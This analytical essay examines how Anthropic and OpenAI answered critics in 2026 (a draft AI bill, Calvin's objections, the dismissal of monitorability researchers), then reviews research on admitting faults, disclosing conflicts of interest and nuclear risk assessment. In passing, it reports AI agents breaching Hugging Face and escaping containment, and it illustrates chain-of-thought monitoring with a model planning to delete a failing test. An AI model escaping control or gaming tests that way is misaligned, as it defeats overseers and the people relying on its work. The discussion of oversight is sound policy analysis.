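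Cimino mostly defended the draft on blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent occupational and chemical hazards. This rebuttal advanced the debate. In reply, thezvi said that under section 13 of the occupational safety law, the government can get a temporary order before the employer is notified, so the comparison supports a faster procedure. He also thinks the comparison understates the danger, because a mistake with a very capable AI model might be impossible to undo.

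Cimino did not mention that the judge is told to weigh the harm of making an order but not the harm of declining to make one. His worry about abuse explains why the judge should consider the developer's losses, but not why the instructions leave out the harm of declining.

Cimino explained that the risk thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and welcomed further dialogue, but suggested no new figure or date. Their origin in state law is a weak reason to keep the thresholds, particularly when Cimino half agreed that they were out of date. thezvi objected that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the incident would not have triggered anything under such thresholds. That objection may be wrong, since the draft concerned imminent risks as well as damage already done, and a judge might have seen a larger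 danger in agents that had escaped control. The breach is still a useful test case, and Cimino did not address it in his answer.

Critics had asked whether the bill took account of what AI agents had done over the summer. Cimino could point to changes Anthropic had already made, under which a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, and labs would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Even thezvi, who considered the bill unacceptable, called the power to halt internal use a big improvement. Cimino promised more proposals on evaluators "soon" and said that in the coming months Anthropic would explore how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

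Some critics wanted changes in the opposite direction. David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, complained that the draft would count too many systems as frontier models and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic could not have satisfied both sides, so it had to refuse some requests.

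### Nathan Calvin's nine items and Dario Amodei's reply

On 19 October, Calvin wrote that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). His criticism extended beyond the bill to nine things the company had done in the past year, which thezvi lists.

Four of the nine are about speed: an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. Two are about safety policies. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It also wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. The other three are the draft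 bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about its test incidents, which Anthropic later walked back.

Calvin names what he criticises, and his reason is usually easy to infer, but he does not state in the items what change he wants. Readers can guess it for the bill, but it is much less obvious whether he wants Anthropic to disband the chip team, delay it, or merely stop presenting itself as cautious while running it. That gave Amodei some freedom to choose what to answer.

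Amodei replied on 21 October. He thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. He agreed that some of the examples were mistakes, but argued that many of the others followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years, which he calls the "race to the top". In his account, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build AI responsibly by showing that a company can do so, and this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier.

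#### Chips, computing power and automated research

According to thezvi's summary, Amodei described the four items about speed as ordinary business that began before his September call for the industry to slow down. That timing explains how the spending started, but not why it should continue at the same rate after he had said publicly that AI was moving too fast.

The appeal to strategy is a better answer because it addresses the objection. If rivals copy only the leading companies, Anthropic has to be among the leaders, which takes chips and computing power. Calvin can then argue about whether the strategy works. Amodei (2026) describes one of its mechanisms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says then "become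 much more interested" in the practice.

The evidence for the strategy is mixed. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment in September to accept embedded evaluators. But Anthropic had meant its Responsible Scaling Policy to spread in the same way, and in February it suggested that this hadn't happened, according to Duffy and Eadicicco. Amodei also concedes in the November essay that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The strategy's value therefore depends on whether Anthropic improves its rivals' safety by more than it accelerates their work, and neither list measures that.

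He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This is hard to reconcile with the comment about second place. The footnote also weakens the case for spending whatever it takes to stay in the lead, as thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

#### The safety policies

According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Whether this answers Calvin's complaint depends on the kind of flexibility. In the policy, Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so it leaves room in how it assesses risk. That is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but it doesn't address Calvin's complaint, because a company can promise to stop when a model is too dangerous without specifying in advance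 how it will determine that.

Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would favour less careful rivals is more relevant because it addresses the promise Calvin wanted Anthropic to keep, though he may think the argument is wrong. Flexibility is a weaker defence of the compliance framework, since Calvin complained that the framework had no binding rules on internal use, and calling it flexible nearly concedes his point.

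#### The letter, the comment and the bill

Amodei conceded that the last three items "could have been handled better" and took responsibility for them. thezvi understood him to mean that the right number of errors is not zero. This is reasonable up to a point, since a company that never made a mistake in public would probably be saying very little.

The admission contained hardly anything to check, though. Anthropic had already accommodated the objection to the letter by walking it back before he wrote. He didn't say whether the fault with the bill was in how Anthropic circulated it or in its contents. A company that regrets only the handling might consult its critics earlier next time and propose much the same law.

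#### The counter-list

Amodei also gave his own list of things Anthropic had done in the same year that were good for safety but commercially costly. They include its support for California's AI safety law (SB 53), its public clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its advocacy of export controls on chips, and its filter against biological weapons. A filter that misses almost nothing dangerous will also block many harmless requests, and Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filter is and that competitors advertise more permissive models.

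The most persuasive item is the delay of Mythos, a family of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had the models in February but offered them only to a limited group of partners, for defensive work, until June, when it had better safeguards and released them generally. Amodei thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months. A company that cared only about revenue would have had every reason to sell the models at once, so the delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic never accepts losses for the sake of safety. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could rule out other motives. thezvi accepts that the decisions on the list were costly, but suspects that other considerations, not all of them public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

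The list provides little evidence about the nine items individually. Holding back a model in spring cannot show that the bill's standard for blocking models was right. Amodei claims that his examples "far outweigh" Calvin's, but he selected them for their cost to Anthropic, and a decision can cost a company a great deal without making anyone much safer. One of his examples makes the bill harder to explain. In June, Amodei had argued publicly that the government should be able to block the release of models, but by October Anthropic was circulating a bill under which doing so would have been very difficult.

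Calvin's list can't measure a company's overall record either, since it consists of nine examples chosen by a critic. Each example is right or wrong on its own, so the best reply addresses them one by one.

### The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misalignment, and he and Korbak both studied monitorability, which is how far a model's written reasoning lets overseers see what it is doing. If a model told to repair a program writes that deleting the failing test would be quicker, a person or another program reading its reasoning can step in. If nobody could read the reasoning, overseers would see no sign of the plan until the model had deleted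 the test.

OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust that it did not specify. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies. They deny leaking information to the press about new designs that are harder to monitor, and say the resulting article damaged their own work.

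Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's rules on dealing with outsiders, which the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. He says he discussed this work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this to the executive within minutes.

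The reasons for the dismissals remain disputed. The letter comes from people defending their reputations, while an employer may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little about former staff. The two accounts may not differ much on the facts, since when rules are still changing, a company can treat something as a breach that its staff thought was normal. A neutral investigator could easily settle some of the dispute. For example, Wang's request to the IT department should have left a record.

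The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its September commitment to embedded evaluators and preserve the monitorability of its models. They also recommended that it publicly reaffirm its open culture and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, OpenAI and other frontier developers "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". They also called industry-wide coordination important and said they hoped OpenAI would support the employees working on it.

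OpenAI agreed that an "industry-wide commitment" is needed. This answers the researchers' request for coordination, but not their request that OpenAI hold back while companies still depend on monitoring. A company could sincerely want a joint commitment and, until there was one, keep building models whose reasoning is harder to read.

OpenAI might have a good reason for waiting. If less readable designs prove cheaper or more capable, a company that gave them up alone could lose ground to rivals that didn't, and the models people used would be no easier to monitor. That would be a rebuttal, like Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. OpenAI wants a commitment from everyone, but it hasn't made this argument for one, or offered a date or a draft text. It has therefore accepted the request for coordination while absorbing the request for restraint.

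The researchers made this easier by putting both requests under one heading. They could have asked separately whether OpenAI would refrain from such designs for, say, six months while it negotiated with other companies, since a yes or no to that question would be hard to misread.

The dismissals also complicate the agreement, because Balesni had been doing the work that OpenAI says is needed. The agreement is hard to take seriously if the company dismissed him for pursuing that work, but there is no contradiction if it dismissed him for mishandling confidential material. OpenAI could show that there is no contradiction by giving the work to somebody else.

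### What had changed by December

The largest visible change came from Anthropic. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, and slowing frontier AI development more generally. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the proposals would let the government block models found to be unsafe and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. About six weeks earlier, Cimino had said that Anthropic would explore policies on the industry's pace "in the coming months", so on this point the company did roughly what he said it would.

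Amodei went further than Cimino on state law. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go beyond it in most areas. As a statement of principle, this answers much of the objection to the draft.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also rewrote the bill. iXBT reported on 22 October that the company had not yet presented a final version. On 30 November, Bullock said that Anthropic had so far used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", and that this bill did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. This suggests that no stronger version had become public by then, though Anthropic could have shown one privately to a few congressional offices, as it did with the first version.

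In October, Bullock found the bill "pretty reasonable" and could imagine a respectable motive for its weak points. By the end of November, he thought it consistent with a company that wants as little oversight as possible while it races ahead. He may have learned more in between, but the bill had not changed. He proposed a good test, in which somebody would write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic would say publicly whether it supports it. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, but said he would love to be wrong.

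Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, gives January as the new starting date and notes that Anthropic had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. The delay is a real change if it happened as described, but only Anthropic had seen the original schedule. An evaluator with access to the company's internal plans could confirm the delay.

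Calvin wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to stop, but Amodei restated it only loosely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade him, and thezvi saw no explanation of how he would find out in time.

The critics' complaints in October may not explain Anthropic's move in November, because other things could have led to the same essay. Amodei had already called for a slower pace on 12 September, more than a month before Calvin's post. He says he also fought an attempt in 2025 to override state AI laws, so his sentence about a federal floor may express an old opinion. By the time the essay appeared, Democrats had also won control of Congress from January, and more researchers had warned publicly of catastrophe.

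Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the October criticism influenced the sentence on state law and that it didn't. If Amodei would have written that sentence with 90% probability under the critics' influence, and with 60% probability anyway, then reading it should raise their confidence in the influence only from 50% to 60%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

A change to a detail that hardly anyone but the critics had raised would be better evidence. For example, if a later version of the bill required judges to weigh the harm of taking no action against a dangerous model, that would suggest Calvin very likely influenced it.

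In OpenAI's case, the recommendation on embedded evaluators is the easiest to follow up. After Amodei's essay appeared, thezvi wrote that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access that "employee-like" implies. To follow up on monitorability, readers could check whether overseers can read the reasoning of OpenAI's next models as well as that of its current ones.

| Objection | Reply | Class of response | Later change |
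|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is speeding up AI (Calvin) | Ordinary business, and part of the race to the top | Rebuttal | Next pretraining run delayed by at least six weeks, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to stop (Calvin) | The policy needs flexibility | Rebuttal, if it means that pausing alone would not help | A general statement that it would stop, without a criterion |
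| The bill overrides too much state law | Wording "not precise enough"; revision promised | Accommodation promised, without a date | Amodei favours a federal floor; a redraft is unconfirmed |
| The bill makes models too hard to block | The power needs protection against abuse | Rebuttal, except on the one-sided weighing of harms | Amodei proposes authority to block unsafe models |
| The bill's risk thresholds are too high | "Probably time to re-evaluate" | Absorption, unless a redraft changes the figures | Unconfirmed |
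| OpenAI should not make models less monitorable (Korbak and colleagues) | An "industry-wide commitment" is needed | Agreement on coordination, absorption of the request for restraint | Depends on its next models |

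## How admitting a fault affects an audience

When Dario Amodei conceded in October 2026 that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, he gave outsiders hardly anything to check. Experiments suggest that such an admission can still improve an audience's opinion of the speaker. Psychologists have studied this with mock trials and invented scandals. In related experiments, they have tested the effect of speakers mentioning an objection to their own case or disclosing a conflict of interest.

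### Revealing a fault before an opponent does

A lawyer who reveals a damaging fact about a client before the other side does is "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic on college students acting as jurors. In the first experiment, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it and the prosecutor then repeated it. In the second experiment, 148 students heard a negligence trial with damaging evidence about the plaintiff's main witness. The evidence was absent from one version, came from the opposing lawyer in another, and came from the witness himself in the third.

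In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it damaged revealed it first. Path analysis, a statistical method for checking whether data fit a proposed chain of causes, suggested that the early admission made that side more credible, and that this credibility led to a better verdict for it. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the lawyer didn't play the fact down.

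Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested the idea outside the courtroom in six experiments with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students. In the main experiment, 201 students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself. They rated his trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 3.76 when the committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed, a gain of roughly half a standard deviation.

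Other students also read either why he had decided to come forward or how his team had found the donation. Neither explanation added anything of substance about the offence, but they raised his trustworthiness score further, to 5.63 and 5.73 respectively.

The researchers pooled all six experiments and reported the effects as correlations (*r*), which are 0 if the choice of message makes no difference and 1 if it accounts for every difference between the students. Confessing, rather than being exposed by someone else, had an effect of 0.13 on trustworthiness, 0.09 on credibility and 0.08 on perceived expertise. These correlations are calculated across students in every condition, which makes the gap between any two conditions look smaller. The paper also reports an effect of 0.13 on trustworthiness for each added explanation, but the test statistics, about 3.6 for explanations and 7.0 for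 confessing, imply that explaining added only about half as much as confessing. Explanations did not make the speaker seem more expert.

The students apparently did not care whether the speaker had put things right. Some versions said that he had, for instance by returning the money, but in the pooled data this neither raised trust nor changed the benefit of confessing. This is the most direct evidence that an admission can benefit a speaker who has not repaired the harm, but it is weaker than the large sample suggests. Only one experiment, with 213 Spanish students, varied the repair as a separate factor. In each of the others, the repair appeared in every version, in none, or only with certain messages.

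Most of the speakers in these stories were individuals, but Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite research on organisations in a crisis. Claeys and others found that an organisation may seem more credible if it expresses sadness about the consequences when disclosing a crisis than if it is unemotional. Expressing sadness usually takes much less work than fixing the fault.

Admitting a fault does not always help. For a thesis at the University of Tennessee, Kathrine Williams (2011) measured how much 120 people liked a stranger. Some heard something unflattering about the stranger from the stranger, some heard it from the experimenter, and the rest did not hear it. The results mostly did not fit her hypotheses, and she thought problems with the experiment might be the reason.

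It isn't necessarily foolish to trust people more after they confess. Suppose that half of all speakers are honest, that honest speakers volunteer a fault 60% of the time, and that dishonest ones do so 30% of the time. A listener who hears a confession should then raise the probability that the speaker is honest from 50% to 67%:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67.

If a newspaper is about to report the fault, though, honest and dishonest speakers might both confess 90% of the time, so a confession wouldn't help the listener tell them apart. People seem to allow for this to some extent. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research by Krylova and others which found that confessing earns more credibility when nobody else was likely to discover the fault.

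Admitting a fault can give an audience good reason to trust the speaker's honesty more, but it does not fix the fault. A plant operator who volunteers that the backup pumps stand below flood level may deserve more trust for saying so, but a flood would still submerge the pumps.

### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

In the stealing-thunder experiments, the audience usually learned of the fault whether or not the speaker admitted it. Researchers have also studied cases where the speaker could have left an objection out. They compare "one-sided" messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with "two-sided" messages, which mention them and sometimes also refute them.

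In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of 107 studies comparing one-sided messages with messages that mentioned an objection. The studies had 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a blog post on his findings. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that in 42 of the studies, messages that raised and refuted an objection were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. In the other 65, messages that mentioned an objection without refuting it were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, at −0.05.

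In 100 comparisons between randomly chosen readers, a reader who saw the objection refuted would be more persuaded than a reader of a one-sided message about 54 or 55 times. A reader who saw the objection only mentioned would be more persuaded than a reader of the one-sided message about 47 times.

Admitting a fault affects credibility differently in advertising than in other messages. O'Keefe found that speakers outside advertising became more credible and more persuasive when they refuted an objection, but no more credible when they only mentioned it. Advertisers who mentioned a drawback without refuting it became more credible but no more persuasive.

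These averages count against the idea that absorption, acknowledging an objection without answering it, always helps an institution persuade people. If nobody else is going to raise the objection, mentioning it without answering it gives people a reason to disagree and no reason to dismiss the objection, so silence would persuade slightly more of them. If a critic is about to publish, silence won't keep the objection from the audience, and the situation is closer to the mock trials, where speaking first helped. The outcomes measured also differ, since students can trust a politician more for confessing without agreeing with him about anything else.

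The effect of a refutation can also depend on how carefully the audience thinks about it. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes experiments in which people had more or less reason to think about a message, for example because the topic affected them personally. Good arguments were more persuasive than bad ones, and their advantage grew when people thought harder. A weak reply to a technical objection might therefore satisfy casual newspaper readers but not the engineers on a licensing board. An institution with a good answer has reason to welcome close reading.

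A press office can't rely on these findings in a particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or raise opposing arguments. The average difference in persuasiveness between the options was typically small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall 95% of the time. These intervals included both positive and negative values, so the message that works better on average will sometimes work worse. Both messages may still be very persuasive, since these figures measure only the difference between them.

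### Disclosing a conflict of interest

People can disclose a conflict of interest without giving it up. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosure can leave listeners worse off, even though it should help them discount the advice. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be advisers or estimators. Over six rounds, the estimators guessed the value of jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one of three groups, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more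 when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Advisers in one of these two groups had to disclose this incentive in large bold type directly under their advice.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
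| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 to $7.10, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The estimators became warier, but not enough to offset the increase. Suggestions rose by $4.00 after disclosure, while the average gap between suggestion and guess widened by less than $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. The drop in estimators' earnings was also just short of significance.

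The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average estimate with disclosure in the table was almost exactly right. The students tended to underestimate the coins, and inflated advice happened to push them towards the truth. Guesses for individual jars were still further off with disclosure than without it, because they missed by more in both directions.

A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using houses near the campus, whose prices people judged more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose their interest wrote the disclosure by hand. They suggested prices averaging $51,562 above their own private estimates, compared with $31,351 for advisers who had the same incentive but disclosed nothing, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more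 after disclosure, but they still earned only $0.87 per house, over a third less than the $1.37 estimators earned without disclosure.

Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may expect the listener to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, or they may feel entitled to push harder because the listener has been warned. A later paper by the same team, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examines both mechanisms.

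Listeners find it hard to ignore a suggested number. In a further experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers told some of them that the figure came from somebody trying to push their answer up or down. Answers after high figures averaged about 0.7 standard deviations above answers after low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference.

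Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews their experiments. They found less bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation (Koch and Schmidt), when listeners could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first (Sah).

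Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so anyone could later see that advice outside it was a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a dishonest adviser was certain to be penalized if the listener chose to impose a penalty. However, a doctor who takes money from a drug company and prescribes its drug can sincerely believe that the drug is best for the patient, and nobody can easily show otherwise.

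Cain's objection is a good one, even though he was defending his own earlier results, and it helps explain why the experiments had different results. Disclosure probably works best where people can check the advice afterwards. Anyone with a tape measure can check an operator's claim about the height of a pump. But there may never be a clear test of a developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so readers can't count on making the right allowance for the developer's interests, however prominently it discloses them.

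Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow it, because they did not want to seem to distrust the adviser. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. It may therefore affect an inspector meeting an operator in person more than someone reading a published report alone.

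The advisers in the coin and house experiments had to disclose their conflicts of interest, whereas the politician chose to confess. An institution that volunteers a conflict of interest might earn trust for doing so and also feel freer to overstate its case, but neither set of experiments tested both effects together.

### From students to safety institutions

The speakers in these trials and stories were mostly lawyers, witnesses, politicians and doctors, and those in the coin and house experiments were other participants. None was an AI company or a regulator. Students reading about an invented politician have no history with him and nothing at stake, but a regulator may deal with the same operator for decades and remember its earlier promises.

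The stealing-thunder experiments also measured opinions shortly after the message. The politician was invented, so the students never learned whether he took more prohibited money. If he had, their trust might have collapsed. Researchers could test this by telling one group that a company had admitted a fault and another that an inspector had exposed it. Six months later, they could tell half of each group that the fault was still there, then measure trust again. If the early advantage of admitting the fault disappeared or reversed, an admission without a repair would be a poor long-term strategy.

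An audience's reaction also doesn't show why someone admitted a fault. An executive might do so out of conscience, on a lawyer's advice or to win sympathy, and readers of the same words would respond in the same way. Motives were hard to separate even in the coin experiment, where the researchers set the incentives. Advisers who gained from high guesses privately valued the jars at about $16.80 to $16.95, compared with $15.62 for other advisers, even though they earned a bonus for an accurate private estimate. The difference was not statistically significant and may be chance, but Cain thinks some of these advisers may have come to believe their own exaggerations.

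## How safety regimes explain accidents without giving up their methods

An accident can count against a safety claim as heavily as any critic's argument, but people can still disagree about what it shows. When a plant melts down after its operator called it safe, the fault may lie in the plant, the staff or the method experts used to declare the plant safe. Whoever explains the accident largely decides which of these is blamed and what should change.

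In *Disowning Fukushima*, the sociologist John Downer (2013) studied how officials, experts and journalists explained the March 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami cut the power. Experts had calculated that such accidents would almost never happen, and most governments continued to trust similar calculations after the disaster. Downer traces this trust to four arguments for why the accident did not discredit the calculations, and he grants that each contains some truth.

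The calculations are probabilistic risk assessments. Engineers list the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates into a rate of core damage for the whole plant. If each of two backup generators fails to start one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a single flood can disable both generators, the failures are not independent and the multiplication is invalid. Something like this happened at Fukushima.

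### Four defences of the calculation

The boldest defence is that the assessment did not fail. Every reactor has a design basis, the set of conditions that its designers assume it must survive, and the tsunami far exceeded the one for Fukushima. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant's performance could "actually be considered a 'success'" given the size of the disaster. Under this defence, the engineers are not at fault, because they built the plant to the specification they received. The same defence would also be fair after a contained accident, since reactors have containment structures because parts sometimes fail.

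The size of the 2011 tsunami does not excuse the people who estimated how likely a meltdown was at Fukushima, because choosing a realistic flood was part of their job. Downer (2014) reports in *In the Shadow of Tomioka* that geologists knew a similar tsunami had struck the same area in 869, and that their data suggested one comes about every thousand years. Before 2011, an often-quoted estimate was one severe accident per 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. If a thousand-year wave was enough to melt the reactors at Fukushima, tsunamis alone made the risk there about 100 times greater than that estimate.

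Others accepted that Fukushima's assessment had failed but denied that this mattered elsewhere. The *Guardian* columnist George Monbiot called Fukushima "a crappy old plant" and pointed out that its newer neighbour, Fukushima Daini, had survived the same tsunami. This defence is sound if the difference between the plants explains the accident and someone has checked that other plants do not share the weakness. Downer replies that Fukushima's reactors were an American model, the General Electric Mark 1, and that 32 reactors of that model were still operating worldwide. American regulators had repeatedly reassessed the model and found it safe. After the accident, they admitted that their assessments had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators.

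The defence also has a poor history. In 1983, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was "practically impossible" in the type of Soviet reactor used at Chernobyl. Three years later, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and many Western officials described it as a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

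Those who blamed rule-breaking could point to real misconduct. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had reportedly concealed safety breaches for years, and Japan's nuclear regulator answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A report to the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made. But the risk calculation can be defended on these grounds only if the rule was clear, following it would have prevented the accident, and the calculation included a realistic allowance for people breaking it. Downer thinks nuclear assessments fail the last condition.

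A small allowance can matter a great deal. Suppose that a reactor would melt down once in a million years if everyone always followed the rules. In one year out of 100, somebody skips an important check, and the risk for that year rises to one in 1,000. The average yearly risk is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/91,000,

which is eleven times the risk with perfect staff. Even willing staff cannot always comply, because no rulebook covers every emergency.

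Finally, an institution can admit that its calculation was wrong and say it has fixed the flaw. In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to make some urgent changes by the end of 2016. Around the same time, it approved new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply its wider lessons from Fukushima, and its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the approval. This defence is sound if the repair removes the cause, is made at every plant that shares that cause, and passes an independent check.

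A good repair, such as a higher sea wall, addresses the objection that plants have too little protection against floods, but not Downer's objection that experts cannot know what else they have overlooked. A better answer to Downer would be a record of serious hazards that assessors found by calculation before any accident revealed them.

Downer accepts that experts may keep a method after one bad result. An amateur who finds that water boils at 98°C has probably discovered a faulty thermometer, not an error in physics. Each of the four defences similarly explains an accident without rejecting the method, and any one of them may be right. But they become less convincing when experts need a new one after each of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

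### One meltdown in 1.6 million years

The French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator that its new reactor, the EPR, would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million reactor-years. Downer compares this with two estimates of how often reactors have melted down. The physicist M. V. Ramana put the rate at one in 3,000 reactor-years, and Behnam Taebi and others put it at between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. By the second estimate, meltdowns have been about 440 to 1,230 times as frequent as Areva expects for the EPR.

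The historical meltdown rate depends on how one counts. By 2011, the world's civil reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five had melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), which is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives one per 4,800. Counting three makes sense for a rate per reactor, but a single tsunami caused all three, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence against the calculations.

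These 14,500 years are enough to test a rate of one in a few thousand, but not a rate of one in 1.6 million:

| True rate, per reactor-year | Meltdowns to expect in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of none at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,300 | 11.2 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 3,600 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.145 | 86.5% |
| 1 in 1.6 million | 0.009 | 99.1% |

If no reactor had ever melted down, the two highest rates would look very unlikely. But a clean record would hardly help anyone choose between rates of one in 100,000 and one in 1.6 million, because it would be likely under both. To support Areva's figure with 95% confidence, operators would need about 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage, which is 12,000 years of running 400 EPRs. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) likewise says that gathering enough evidence to confirm such figures would take thousands of years.

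Accidents can refute a very low predicted rate much sooner, but only for the kind of reactor that had them. Areva's figure of one accident in 1.6 million years of operation was for the EPR, a new design, not for reactors from the 1960s. The historical accident rate therefore does not show that Areva's figure is wrong.

The older figure of one in 100,000 is a fairer comparison for the old fleet. If that figure had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents by 2011 would have been about one in 2,200. Leaving out Chernobyl raises the chance of the remaining two to about 1%. But as Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox*, anyone who leaves out Chernobyl because its design was different should also leave out all the years in which reactors of that design ran safely. Bad luck remains a possible but poor explanation for the accidents.

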